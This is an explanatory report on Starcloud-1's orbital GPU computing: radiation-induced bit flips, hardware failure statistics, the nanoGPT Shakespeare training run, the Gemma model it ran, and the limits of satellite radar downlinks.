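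These numbers are only a rough guide to the H100. Both products combine a large processor with stacked memory, but sensitivity to radiation depends on the manufacturing process and circuit design. Details of Starcloud-1's shielding are also not public. The wax around its electronics must provide some shielding, since about three centimeters of it has the same mass per unit area as a centimeter of aluminum.

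On October 1, 2026, Google launched a satellite built with Planet Labs to test how four onboard TPUs withstand radiation, temperature extremes and the stress of launch (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). If Google publishes error counts from the flight, engineers will be able to compare them with the beam test results.

### The A6000 and the launch

A rocket launch can break hardware before radiation does. Reaching low Earth orbit takes about 10 minutes and involves intense vibration and acceleration of up to 10 times the force of gravity, according to Rojas. Vibration bends circuit boards, which can crack solder joints or loosen connectors. Large graphics cards are especially vulnerable because they are heavy and hang from a slot designed for a stationary computer.

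In March 2026, The Next Web reported the loss of the A6000 without naming a source or giving a cause. The claim that the card failed during launch may be an inference. Satellite operators usually keep a payload switched off during launch, so the team may have discovered the failure only when it first tried to use the card. In that case, damage from vibration could be hard to distinguish from a fault caused by the vacuum, the cold or the power supply.

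By Johnston's count, Starcloud-1 carried five Nvidia GPUs, and one of them (20 percent) failed before doing any work. Five chips are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and the true chance of losing a GPU in this design could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 70 percent. The wax was presumably solid at launch and may have helped hold the components in place, but it did not prevent this failure.

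In August 2026, Starcloud's engineers were still working out how to toughen the hardware for launch and where to put the radiation shielding on a later satellite, according to Payload's *Starcloud Announces $250M Series A Extension*.

### The H100's record in orbit

The H100 had been in orbit for between three and five months when Johnston told Sequoia Capital in a podcast interview that it had "not had a single restart failure yet", or any other issue in the chip itself that required a restart. The interview is undated, but Johnston said in it that Starcloud had just filed its plan for 88,000 satellites, and the file number in the FCC's *Satellite Space Station Authorizations* (2026) contains the date February 2, 2026. Burke (2026) cited the podcast on April 2 in *Will Starcloud's Orbital Data Centers Solve NVIDIA's Terrestrial Energy Crisis?*

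Johnston's wording does not cover restarts for other reasons, such as a software crash or a drive fault. The cooling system could not support continuous operation, so the computer presumably shut down and restarted routinely, many times. Each shutdown would have cleared any flipped bits from its working memory, including some that might otherwise have caused a crash later.

Burke repeated the claim and concluded that commercial chips can "survive and thrive in space". The article gives no other evidence of the H100's reliability, so it does not independently confirm Johnston's account. There seems to be no later public count of failures. In August, Johnston said data from Starcloud-1 had persuaded Nvidia to invest, but Payload did not report what the data showed.

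### Power supplies and solid-state drives

Johnston said that power delivery and solid-state drives "may need" more attention, but didn't say whether either had failed on Starcloud-1. Both are plausible weak points. Power converters contain transistors that switch relatively high voltages, and a single heavy ion can burn one out. A solid-state drive has its own small processor, which can freeze, and it generates higher voltages internally to write data. Even an undamaged H100 can't be used without a working power converter and a drive to start from.

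An earlier computer in space had the same trouble with its drives. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) sent its first Spaceborne Computer, built from ordinary commercial servers, to the International Space Station in 2017 and got it back in 2019. The computer worked, but HPE says nine of its 20 solid-state drives failed. It flew lower than Starcloud-1 and inside a pressurized cabin, so conditions for its drives were in some respects easier.

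Some drives tolerate radiation much better than others. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes tests from August 2022 in which The Aerospace Corporation, a US research organization, put four drive models in a proton beam for about eight hours in total. A small Nvidia Jetson computer repeatedly wrote patterns to each drive and read them back. The two Western Digital drives froze or malfunctioned a tenth as often as the Greenliant and Swissbit drives, and the radiation destroyed a Greenliant drive.

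The team expected about one such interruption every two years for one of the Western Digital models at Starcloud-1's altitude of around 500 kilometers. Interruptions at that rate are manageable for a single drive, and a satellite can carry spares. The team later added OpenZFS, a file system that detects damaged data using stored checksums and can repair it from a second copy.

### Does randomness make bit flips harmless?

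Johnston told Sequoia Capital that GPUs should do well in space because their workloads are "stochastic", or partly random. If someone asks ChatGPT twice for a poem about space, it will write two different poems of the same quality, so a bit flip that leads to yet another poem does no harm.

Many bit flips do no noticeable harm to a language model's output, but some do. To produce each word or part of a word, the model calculates a probability for every possible continuation, and the program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Only the pick is meant to be random. A flip that changes a probability from 12.0 to 12.1 percent will almost never matter, but if a flip ruins the calculation, the probabilities are meaningless and picking from them produces nonsense.

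The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits. Many models store each of their numbers, called weights, in 16 bits, with one for the sign, eight for the scale and seven for the digits. If the last digit bit flips in a weight of 0.5, the weight becomes about 0.504, a change too small to notice. If the highest scale bit flips, the same weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which is likely to make everything the model adds to it negligible.

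The effect of a bit flip also depends on where it occurs. An error in a passing calculation may spoil one answer, but a wrong weight in memory can affect every answer until the computer reloads the model. During training, the program uses the faulty result to adjust other weights, so the error can spread and end up in the saved model. A flip in an instruction or a memory address may crash the program.

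Many tasks also have only one right answer. A program that looks for ships in radar images, which is close to what Starcloud offers its customers, must report a ship where there is one and nowhere else. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) exposed a small image-recognition system to protons while it repeatedly classified the same ten pictures. In one episode it gave 39 wrong answers in a row, each time naming a category that did not appear in any of the pictures. It kept answering at its normal speed, so a watchdog that only checks whether a program is still responding would not have detected the errors.

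Faults began nine times in that experiment, always under a wide beam that also covered the memory chip and other parts of the board, and never under a narrower beam centered on the main chip. This fits Johnston's remark that the H100 was tougher than its surroundings, although nine is a small number and the chip tested was very different from the H100.

A better argument for Johnston's conclusion is that serious errors are rare. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimated that a TPU in orbit, answering one request per second, would give a silently corrupted result about once in 3 million requests. They thought this rate was probably acceptable for inference. A customer who needs more certainty can run important requests twice and compare the answers, or regularly check the weights against a known copy.

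They were more cautious about training and wanted further study of the effects and remedies. The problem grows with the number of chips. At 8.8 silent errors per chip per year, a job on 1,000 TPUs would have about one an hour, and each could corrupt a result that all the chips share. Starcloud trained its Shakespeare model on a single H100, which provides little evidence about errors in training across many chips.

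### What one chip can prove

A longer record without failures is stronger evidence that a chip is reliable. If a chip fails at random at a constant rate of λ times per year, the chance of seeing no failure in T years is e^(−λT), which drops to 5 percent when λT is about 3. So after T years without a failure, one can say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 3/T per year.

For the three to five months before Johnston's interview, this gives an upper limit of 7 to 12 restarts per year. An H100 that needed a restart every six months on average would still have had a roughly 43 to 61 percent chance of going that long without one. The limit is higher if one counts only the hours when the chip was on. The highest duty cycle estimated from Johnston's power figures is 10 percent, which would make three to five months in orbit only 9 to 15 days of operation.

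Google's results support the same conclusion. If the H100 were exactly as sensitive as the TPU, and every uncorrectable memory error forced a restart, the chance of getting through the whole period without a restart would be about 90 percent at 150 rads a year and a 10 percent duty cycle. The clean record is therefore expected, and it would be hard to tell a radiation-tolerant chip from an average one on that basis.

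Permanent failures matter more for the business, because nobody can replace a broken chip on these satellites. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that a failure rate even 10 percent higher than on Earth "would basically wipe out all of the savings from the energy". Detecting such a difference requires knowing how often H100s fail on the ground.

The Meta training cluster that 3DTested described gives a rough failure rate for H100s. Meta used 16,384 of them to train its Llama 3 model and, over 54 days, attributed 148 interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to their memory. That is 220 failures in about 2,400 GPU-years, or 9 percent per GPU per year. The share of chips that failed permanently was probably lower, since a reset or repair can restore some.

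If Johnston meant a relative increase of 10 percent, the failure rate in orbit would be about 10 percent a year instead of 9, and the claim would be roughly right. An H100 that draws 700 watts all year uses about 6,100 kilowatt-hours. In the same interview, Johnston compared energy at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour in space with 8 cents on Earth, which would save about $310 a year per chip. If an H100 costs $30,000 (an assumed price), an extra 0.9 percentage points of failures would cost about $270 a year per chip, slightly less than the energy savings.

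Such a small difference is very hard to measure. If engineers expect N failures at the ground rate, the actual number will typically vary by about √N by chance. They can reliably detect a 10 percent excess only if it is at least about 2.5 times that variation, which requires 0.1N = 2.5√N, or N = 625. (This is for a one-sided test at 95 percent confidence that finds a real excess 80 percent of the time.) At a failure rate of 9 percent per year, 625 failures take about 6,900 GPU-years, or almost 1,400 H100s running for five years.

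Johnston may instead have meant 10 percentage points, which would raise the rate from 9 to 19 percent a year. Fewer than 100 GPU-years would be enough to detect that. Starcloud-1 is far short of even that, because a full year in orbit at a 10 percent duty cycle adds a tenth of a GPU-year of operation.

Even a test of one H100 can reveal a severe problem, because if the chips typically failed within days of reaching orbit, this one probably would have too. Johnston told MCJ that only a few months before the flight, most people had said an H100 could not run in space. The flight disproved that, but Starcloud still needs to know whether the chips last about as long in orbit as they do on Earth.

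### More radiation in higher orbits

Starcloud-1's record also comes from a fairly mild environment. In the MCJ interview, Johnston described dawn-dusk orbits at around 1,200 kilometers and said solar panels there would most likely need cover glass because of "much higher radiation". The chips would also be exposed to more radiation, because a satellite at that altitude passes through more of the inner radiation belt, where the Earth's magnetic field traps energetic protons.

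Nobody can infer the dose for such a satellite from Starcloud-1's results, because the dose depends on the exact orbit, the shielding and the Sun's activity. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* calls for modeling it for each mission instead of using one universal number. But Google's tests give an idea of the margin. The FCC filing lists a five-year lifetime for Starcloud's planned satellites. If the dose exceeded 400 rads a year, memory like the TPU's would reach 2,000 rads, the level at which Google first saw irregularities, within those five years. That yearly dose is less than three times what Google expects in its lower orbit.

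More shielding could reduce the dose but would add launch mass. If the chips received ten times the dose Google estimated, a TPU running continuously would produce a silent error about every four days, and its memory would reach the 2,000-rad mark after 16 months.

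## What did training a language model on Shakespeare in orbit involve?

Adi Oltean, Starcloud's chief engineer, announced on December 10, 2025 that the company had trained nanoGPT in orbit on the complete works of Shakespeare and then used the model to produce text. Starcloud has not published the settings or the results. nanoGPT's standard Shakespeare example would take about a minute on an H100 and well under an hour on a laptop. If Starcloud used something similar, the run showed that ordinary training software works in orbit, but it needed only about a hundred-billionth of the computation used to train a recent leading AI model.

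nanoGPT is a program for training models, and the user chooses how big the model is and what text it learns from. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, kept the code short: about 300 lines define the model and about 300 more train it. Karpathy greeted the news from orbit with the words "It begins", which Starcloud quotes on its page about the satellite. Johnston repeated the claim to MCJ the next day without adding technical details.

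### How the training works

The program first turns the text into tokens, which are numbers that stand for pieces of text. Most language models use words and parts of words as tokens, but nanoGPT's standard Shakespeare example uses single characters. According to *Model Card — shakespeare-nanogpt-1 (v1)*, which describes a model that a user trained this way, the text contains 65 different characters, including capitals, punctuation and line breaks. The program sets aside a tenth of the text to test the model on passages it was not trained on.

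The settings for the example are in a file called *train_shakespeare_char.py*. At each step, the program picks 64 random excerpts of 256 characters, and the model predicts the next character at every position. One step therefore produces 64 × 256, or 16,384, predictions. Each prediction assigns a probability to each of the 65 possible characters. After "To be, or not to b", a good model gives "e" a high probability.

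The program then measures the error, called the loss. For a single prediction, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct character. If the correct character is "e", the loss is 0.69 when the model gave it a probability of 50 percent and 4.6 when the probability was 1 percent. The program averages the loss over all 16,384 predictions.

Next, it works backward through the model to find how each weight w affects this average, and adjusts the weight accordingly:

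w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

L is the loss and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment. The actual method, AdamW, also takes each weight's recent adjustments into account. The Shakespeare example runs for 5,000 steps, and its learning rate peaks at 0.001 and falls to 0.0001 by the end.

Foreman (2023), in *Shakespeare*, published a log of the same example running on the ground. The table shows how the loss changed.

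| Steps completed | Loss on the training text | Loss on the text set aside |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4.30 | 4.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.27 | 1.52 |
| 2,000 | 1.05 | 1.47 |
| 3,000 | 0.86 | 1.53 |
| 4,000 | 0.70 | 1.62 |

The untrained model was slightly worse than one that assigns equal probability to all 65 characters, which has a loss of ln 65, or 4.17. A loss of 1.47 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among e^1.47, or about 4.3, equally likely characters.

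After 2,000 steps, the model kept improving on the training text but got worse on the text set aside, because it was starting to memorize the plays. Karpathy expected this, and the program saves a new copy of the model only when the loss on the set-aside text falls. In a run like Foreman's, the steps after about 2,000 would mostly not change the saved model.

The finished model produces text one character at a time, predicting each character from the text so far.

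### What Shakespeare-like text can show

Foreman asked the model "What is a supercomputer?" before and after training. The untrained model continued with random letters and punctuation. The trained model began a scene in which a messenger brings news of the queen, and the Bishop of Ely and Buckingham make speeches. Most of the words were real, and the speakers' names were in capitals on their own lines, as in a play. But the model didn't answer the question, and the speeches made little sense.

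The difference shows that a model that started with random weights learned spelling, punctuation and the layout of a script solely by predicting the next character. It did not learn facts, and it cannot follow instructions. *Model Card — shakespeare-nanogpt-1 (v1)* describes the output of such a model as "stylistic mimicry, not coherent prose".

It is also hard to judge the model's output by reading it, because readers expect unusual words and word order from Shakespeare and may overlook mistakes that would be obvious in a news report. The loss on unseen text is a much better measure, since it can be compared directly with other runs on the same text.

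Readable output would rule out a severe hardware fault during the run, such as one that filled the weights with meaningless values. It would be little evidence of how well the H100 tolerates radiation, because the run was probably short. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues measured a rate for Google's TPU of about 8.8 silent errors a year, which makes the chance of one in any given minute about 1 in 60,000. Even if the H100 were a hundred times as sensitive as the TPU, Starcloud's run would almost certainly have had no silent errors.

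A more informative test would repeat the run on the ground with the same GPU model, software and starting random numbers. If the software also fixes the order of the arithmetic, both runs should produce exactly the same weights, and any difference would point to a hardware error or a difference between the two computers. Repeating the comparison hundreds of times would measure how often the results differ. Starcloud has not reported making this comparison.

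### What Starcloud has and has not published

The table compares Starcloud's statements about the run with nanoGPT's standard example. The loss and duration in the right-hand column come from Karpathy's instructions for *nanoGPT*.

| Detail | Starcloud's run | Standard Shakespeare example |
|---|---|---|
| Program | nanoGPT | nanoGPT |
| Text | "Complete works" | About 1.1 million characters |
| Model size | Not published | 10.65 million weights |
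| Starting point | Not published | Random weights |
| Number of steps | Not published | 5,000 |
| Best loss on unseen text | Not published | 1.47 |
| Duration | Not published | About 3 minutes on an Nvidia A100 |
| Power used | Not published | Not stated |
| Identical run on the ground | Not published | Not applicable |

It is unclear which text Starcloud used. The standard file contains only part of Shakespeare's work, since the complete plays and poems run to roughly five million characters. Oltean may have meant the complete works literally, in which case Starcloud prepared its own file, or may have used the phrase loosely for the standard one. The second explanation is plausible because Karpathy calls the standard file "the works of Shakespeare" in his instructions.

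Whether the model started from random weights matters more. Another Shakespeare example in nanoGPT starts from GPT-2, which OpenAI had already trained on a large amount of web text, and trains it further on the plays. This fine-tuning can take just a few minutes on one GPU, according to nanoGPT's instructions. Karpathy's sample from a fine-tuned model is far more coherent than the one from the character model.

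Oltean's wording fits either method. If Starcloud started from random weights, all the learning took place in orbit, but the model was probably tiny. If it fine-tuned GPT-2, the model may have been up to about 150 times larger, but it had already learned English on the ground and learned only Shakespeare's style in orbit. Starcloud describes Starcloud-1 as the first spacecraft "to train an LLM", which most readers would take to mean training a large model from scratch.

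The lack of detail has made some researchers cautious. *SpaceMoE* (2026), an article about running AI models across many satellites, states the H100's launch as fact but says Starcloud-1 "reportedly" ran its AI models.

### How much computation the run needed

The standard example gives a reasonable estimate of the scale of the training, although Starcloud's settings may have differed. Foreman's log lists 10.65 million weights, and 5,000 steps of 16,384 characters each come to about 82 million characters. The training part of the standard text has about one million characters, according to Optax's *Character-level Transformer on Tiny Shakespeare*, so the program goes through it about 80 times.

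During training, each weight takes part in about six arithmetic operations per token. The model uses two, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction, and working backward takes about four more. The total is therefore:

6 × 10.65 million × 82 million ≈ 5.2 × 10¹⁵ operations

This figure is slightly too low because it leaves out some of the work the model does to compare characters with each other, which adds about 11 percent for a model this small.

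Karpathy's three-minute training run used an A100, Nvidia's previous data-center GPU. The H100's rated speed is about 2.4 to 3.2 times the A100's, depending on the version, so the same run would take roughly 55 to 75 seconds if it sped up in proportion. The actual gain may be smaller because the calculations in each step are too small to use even an A100 fully. Foreman's run reached only about 14 percent of the A100's maximum speed. Even three minutes would probably fit into a single powered period on Starcloud-1, whose batteries and cooling allow only short runs.

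The training also needs little energy. Running for a minute at the satellite's full power of one kilowatt uses about 17 watt-hours, roughly what a phone battery holds. Starting the computer and preparing the program could easily have taken longer than the training.

Using the complete works instead of the standard file would not change the estimate if the number of steps stayed the same, because the program would go through the longer text fewer times, about 18 instead of 80. Fine-tuning would not necessarily take much more computation either. The largest version of GPT-2 has about 1.56 billion weights, but its tokens are longer, so the standard file is only about 300,000 tokens long. Two passes through the file would take about 5.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, almost the same as training the small model from scratch.

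The timing also rules out a much more ambitious run, reproducing the smallest GPT-2 from scratch. Karpathy's program can do this in about four days on eight A100s, or 32 GPU-days. A single H100 would need at least 10 days of continuous operation, or at least 100 days at a duty cycle of 10 percent, and Oltean made the announcement 38 days after launch.

The training did not require an H100. Karpathy describes the Shakespeare example as suitable for "playing on macbooks and such". *Model Card — shakespeare-nanogpt-1 (v1)* describes a model trained with nearly the same settings on an Apple computer in about 16 minutes. That run had only 2,000 steps, but its final loss on unseen text, 1.46, was as good as Karpathy's. In *Running nanoGPT on a MacBook M2 to generate terrible Shakespeare*, Willison also got recognizable dialogue on a laptop, using a model with 3.42 million weights.

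An edge processor on a satellite could probably have trained the same Shakespeare model in minutes or hours, and at least one earlier satellite had trained a small image classifier on board. Starcloud's contribution was to run ordinary training software on an ordinary data-center chip in orbit. This is useful because engineers could then move other programs to the satellite without rewriting them. But the Shakespeare run would have used very little of the H100's memory and would not have kept the chip hot for long.

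### Compared with a leading AI model

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is around 100 billion times the estimate for the Shakespeare run. Newer models may well have used more, since Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and companies often keep their figures private.

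A single H100 could not close this gap by running longer. Large training runs typically use 40 to 70 percent of their chips' maximum speed, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*. At 40 percent, the faster version of the H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. It would need about 40,000 years to train Grok 4, or 400,000 years if it ran only 10 percent of the time.

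Companies get around this by using many chips at once. The largest data center that Epoch AI knows of has as much computing power as about 700,000 H100s. At the same 40 percent, it could do the work in about three weeks, but only if the chips can exchange data fast enough.

### Why large training runs need fast links

The simplest way to use more chips is to give each one a full copy of the model and a different part of the text. Each chip calculates how it would adjust the weights, and they must all combine their results before the next step so that the copies stay the same. When a model is too large for one chip, engineers also split it up, either by dividing individual calculations among several chips or by giving each chip some of the layers. This requires even more communication, because the chips have to pass on intermediate results during every step.

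*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* gives a simple formula for the time this takes:

T = 2L log(N) + 2K(N − 1)/(NB) + γ/N

N is the number of processors, L is the delay on each link, K is the amount of data to combine, B is the speed of the links, and γ represents the computation. Doubling the number of processors halves the last term. The middle term does not shrink, and with many processors it approaches 2K/B. Adding processors therefore helps less and less unless the links also get faster. For GPT-3, a 175-billion-weight model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, communication takes between 20 and 50 percent of the training time even on fast ground networks.

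As a rough example, suppose ten satellites with 100 H100s each trained a model of GPT-3's size, with a full copy on each satellite. At 16 bits per weight, each satellite would have 350 gigabytes of adjustments to combine with the others. If each step covered 3.2 million tokens, the calculations would take about 8 seconds. Combining the results would take about 50 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second laser link, the top speed of those on Starlink satellites, so the GPUs would spend most of their time waiting. With links of 10 terabits per second, the speed that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues want for Google's satellites, the exchange would take half a second.

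Starcloud-1 could not test any of this because it had no other satellite to exchange data with. Even with a second satellite, the Shakespeare run would not have been a demanding test, because the adjustments for its 10.65 million weights take up only about 21 megabytes, which the same laser link could send in less than 2 milliseconds.

Ordinary networks on the ground have the same problem. In his instructions for *nanoGPT*, Karpathy warns that training across several computers without a specialized fast network will "most likely crawl". *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) says that "the network becomes the computer" in large training runs.

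The layout of the network also matters. In a data center, layers of switches let any half of the racks send data to the other half at full speed. Satellites in a flat formation would each have laser links to only a few neighbors. By the formulas in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, 8,000 satellites in a grid would have the capacity of about 90 links between the two halves, compared with at least 4,000 for the same number of racks on the ground. Careful scheduling can reduce this disadvantage by keeping most traffic between neighbors, and some training methods have groups of chips exchange results only once every few hundred steps. The paper still concludes that training the largest models in orbit is unlikely to compete with data centers on Earth, although inference may be feasible.

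### Training or inference?

Johnston also expects orbital computing to serve mainly inference. He told Sequoia Capital that training a leading model in orbit would require a structure at least as powerful as the largest data center on Earth, which he put at perhaps 300 megawatts. By the time Starcloud could dock together a structure of that size, he expected the largest data center on the ground to have reached three gigawatts.

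The largest known data center already exceeds Johnston's figure of 300 megawatts. Epoch AI puts its capacity at about 1.1 gigawatts, so matching it would take about 5,500 of Starcloud's planned 200-kilowatt satellites, compared with 1,500 for 300 megawatts.

Johnston also told Sequoia Capital that training would eventually make up less than 1 percent of AI workloads, so it was "not a very good market to go after anyway". He gave no source for that forecast, which is convenient for Starcloud because it can't yet build what training requires. But the technical argument for inference does not depend on the forecast. Johnston said Starcloud had shown a giant docked structure in its first video so that people would not say training in space was impossible. Starcloud does not plan to sell training, so the Shakespeare run may have served a similar purpose.

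Inference is easier to divide among satellites because users' requests don't depend on each other. One satellite can answer a question without waiting for the rest, and if it fails, another can take over. The ground connection needs to carry only the question and the answer, which are small for text. Johnston expects delays of under 50 milliseconds, about the same as on Starlink.

The best models are too large for one chip, so companies run them on groups of linked GPUs. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026) examines which parts of that work an orbital network could divide among satellites. Another option is to put the whole group in one satellite, which would keep the fastest links on board. A modern rack of 72 GPUs draws about 120 kilowatts, which one of Starcloud's planned satellites could supply. Starcloud-1 was too small to test this, and its single H100 could hold only much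 smaller models.

Investors are also paying for inference. Starcloud raised $250 million in August 2026 to run AI models in orbit (Dina, *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, 2026). Google also chose inference for the first public demonstration on its test satellite, which ran the already trained model Gemma 4 to write a haiku about being in orbit (Slashdot, *Google's First Data Center Satellite Is Online and Writing Poetry*, 2026). That satellite can run one of its four TPUs for roughly 20 minutes at a time, according to the investor newsletter Nexithon Technologies (*Orbital Compute Has Two Business Models. Only One Has a P&L*, 2026). A training run like the Shakespeare example would probably fit into that time, so Google could have trained a small model too.

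## Was it Gemini that ran in orbit, and what other work did the satellite do?

The model came from Gemma, a family that Google lets anyone download, and Starcloud most likely loaded it onto the satellite before launch. Starcloud calls the model "a version of Gemini", which is misleading because Gemini is Google's separate and more powerful commercial family. The satellite has reportedly also processed radar data from Capella Space and run work for military customers. Starcloud has not published results from either job, and the radar data almost certainly did not come directly from a radar satellite.

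### Gemma and Gemini

Starcloud's page about Starcloud-1 describes the satellite as the first "to run a version of Gemini in space", but also quotes Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, congratulating the team on using Google's "open source Gemma models". Johnston told MCJ that Starcloud "ran the first version of Gemini in space", and The Next Web repeated the Gemini name in March 2026. Google itself calls the model Gemma in *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026), an article on its blog that lists Starcloud among the teams running Gemma in orbit.

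Google builds the Gemini and Gemma model families from the same research, but it releases only Gemma's weights. Anyone can download, modify and run them on a computer with no connection to Google. Gemini customers normally send their requests to Google's data centers. Google does not publish the size of its leading Gemini models, but they are almost certainly far larger than any Gemma model.

Google would have had to give Starcloud private weights to run Gemini on a satellite, and a leading Gemini model would probably not have fit on one H100. Starcloud could run Gemma without Google's help or an unusually large computer. A reader who takes Starcloud's wording literally would therefore overestimate both what the satellite ran and how closely Google was involved.

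Starcloud has not disclosed which Gemma model it used. Gemma 3 was the newest main generation at the time of the launch, and NVIDIA lists four sizes. The table gives estimates of what each would require, based on 16 bits per weight, a radio uplink of one megabit per second and 10 minutes of contact per pass over a ground station. The speeds are upper limits for an H100 card, which has to read all the weights from memory for each token and can read about 2 terabytes per second.

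| Gemma 3 model | Input | Memory for the weights | Passes to upload it | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 billion weights | Text | 2 GB | 27 | 1,000 |
| 4 billion weights | Text and images | 8 GB | 107 | 250 |
| 12 billion weights | Text and images | 24 GB | 320 | 83 |
| 27 billion weights | Text and images | 54 GB | 720 | 37 |

All four would fit in an H100's usual 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model's size can't be inferred from the chip. The upload estimates suggest that Gemma was on board at launch. With four passes a day, uploading the 4-billion-weight model would have taken almost four of the five and a half weeks between the launch and the announcement.

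### How the satellite answered a question

CNBC published the satellite's best-known output, a greeting that began "Greetings, Earthlings!" and described its readers as "a fascinating collection of blue and green", as quoted in OODA Loop's summary of the CNBC report. Johnston told MCJ that the satellite was now talking to the team much as ChatGPT might.

The greeting does not show that the model could see the Earth or had access to the satellite's telemetry, the measurements a satellite takes of its own position and condition. Any similar model on the ground could write the same greeting if prompted to speak as a satellite. To answer "Where are you now?" correctly, the model would need telemetry, because its weights contain no information about where the satellite is. A program would have to take the current position from the navigation system and add it to the prompt.

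An operator's question goes to a ground station, which transmits it by radio while the satellite is above the horizon. The onboard computer powers up the GPU if necessary and loads the model. The model processes all the tokens of the question together and keeps the intermediate results in memory, so it does not have to reprocess the whole conversation for each token of the answer. The satellite sends down the finished text during the same pass or a later one.

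*Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions* (2026) describes the extra step needed at the start to answer questions about images. A separate part of the model cuts the picture into small patches and turns them into visual tokens, which the language model then processes along with the words of the question. If the power runs out partway through, the computer loses any intermediate results it hasn't saved. This matters on Starcloud-1 because it can run its H100 for only minutes at a time.

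Starcloud has not published a speed or response time for Gemma in orbit. The radio signal takes about 2 to 9 milliseconds each way at this altitude, and at the speeds in the table an H100 could write a sentence as short as the greeting in under a second. The longest delay is the wait for the satellite to pass over a ground station. Someone who sends a question just after a pass may wait an hour and a half or much longer for an answer. Johnston's figure of under 50 milliseconds applies to the planned constellation.

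### Radar data from Capella Space

Capella operates satellites with synthetic-aperture radar (SAR), which can image the ground at night and through cloud. Each satellite sends out radio pulses and records the echoes as it moves. A computer then combines echoes from many points along the path to produce an image as sharp as one from a much longer antenna. Governments use such images to monitor disasters and the environment, according to NASA's *CSDA Vendor*, a page on the commercial data that NASA buys.

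On December 11, 2025, Johnston told MCJ that the satellite had already run "high powered inference on imagery" and that inference on Capella's radar data was still to come. He did not say where the images came from or which model analyzed them. By late March 2026, The Next Web had reported that Starcloud was processing Capella's data in orbit, which the publication called the "first commercial use case". The article does not cover what the software looked for, how well it worked or whether Capella paid.

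In May, New Space Economy's *Orbital data centers are not really an EO business even for now* (2026) still described the Capella work as planned. This is weak evidence against The Next Web's report, because the New Space Economy article is a general market analysis and may have relied on older statements. Starcloud probably ran some Capella data on the satellite, but the evidence is a single sentence in a news story about a funding round.

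The data could not have arrived by laser from a Capella satellite. SatNews (2021) reported that Capella would install laser terminals on its satellites from late 2022, but the first terminal did not fly until March 2026, on the satellite Acadia-10. In June, Defense Daily reported that Capella was still preparing to test the terminal, and Capella's headline that month was *Capella Prepares to Validate Mynaric Optical Terminal on Latest SAR Satellite* (2026). Johnston describes laser links to customers' satellites as a capability for Starcloud-2 and later.

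Nobody has reported a direct radio link between the two satellites, though one is conceivable. Capella Space normally sends its radar data to its own ground stations over a fast radio link. Starcloud therefore either loaded the data before launch or sent it up from the ground afterward. Preloading seems more likely for large files, because uploading one gigabyte at one megabit per second takes more than two hours of contact time.

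*First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) describes a similar test by another team, which ran an AI model for satellite images on IMAGIN-e, a computer in orbit. Because IMAGIN-e's camera had a power fault, the team uploaded test images, ran the model on them and compared the results with outputs produced on the ground. The test showed that the software worked in orbit, but it could not show that processing there delivers information sooner, because the images had been sent up from Earth. Starcloud's radar work has the same limitation.

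Starcloud has also mentioned fine-tuning, which would make sense before using Gemma on radar images because they look very different from ordinary photographs. An H100 could probably fine-tune all the weights of the 4-billion-weight model, since the usual method needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 64 gigabytes. For the larger models, Starcloud would have to leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on. But Johnston did not report a fine-tuning run in orbit to either MCJ or Sequoia Capital.

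In August, Farabet and Lacombe wrote that teams at NASA, Starcloud and the space software company Satlyt "are running" Gemma in orbit to analyze images, save downlink capacity and route messages between satellites. They did not say which team does what. The present tense is weak evidence that Starcloud-1's H100 was still working that summer, because the article celebrates Gemma's popularity and may be loosely worded.

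### Work for military customers

In December 2025, Johnston also listed paid work for government customers among Starcloud's next steps. In an interview with Sequoia Capital in early 2026, he said the company would be running workloads for various military customers and added, "We already are actually on Starcloud1." He did not name a customer, describe a task or say whether anyone had paid. Such secrecy is normal for military work, but it leaves Johnston's statement as the only evidence.

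Johnston said such contracts pay on the order of a thousand times more per GPU-hour than contracts on the ground. Assuming an H100 rents for $2 an hour on Earth, it would rent for about $2,000 an hour in orbit. The satellite could sell 876 hours a year for about $1.75 million at a 10 percent duty cycle, or 491 hours for about $1 million at 5.6 percent. It cost $2 million or $3 million, depending on the account, so it could pay for itself in one to three years, but only if customers bought every hour. Starcloud has not reported any revenue from the satellite.

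### Why satellites discard most of their data

The argument for paying such prices is that a satellite can send only a small share of its data to the ground. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that a radar satellite may collect 5 gigabytes per second and send down 1 gigabit per second. A byte is 8 bits, so one second of radar data would take 40 seconds to transmit, even while the satellite is in contact with a ground station.

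The rest of the time, the satellite cannot send anything. The share of the data that reaches the ground is:

share = (B × c) / (R × t)

B is the downlink speed, c is the contact time per orbit, R is the rate at which the radar collects data, and t is how long the radar operates per orbit. With 10 minutes of contact, the satellite can send 75 gigabytes, which the radar collects in 15 seconds. If the radar runs for two and a half minutes per orbit, it collects 750 gigabytes, and 90 percent of that has to be stored for later or thrown away.

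Johnston also said that 90 percent of satellite data is thrown away or never used. But the agreement between the figures depends on the assumed times. A radar uses a lot of power and often operates for only a small part of each orbit. An operator with more ground stations, or with a radar that runs for a few seconds at a time, might be able to send down all its data.

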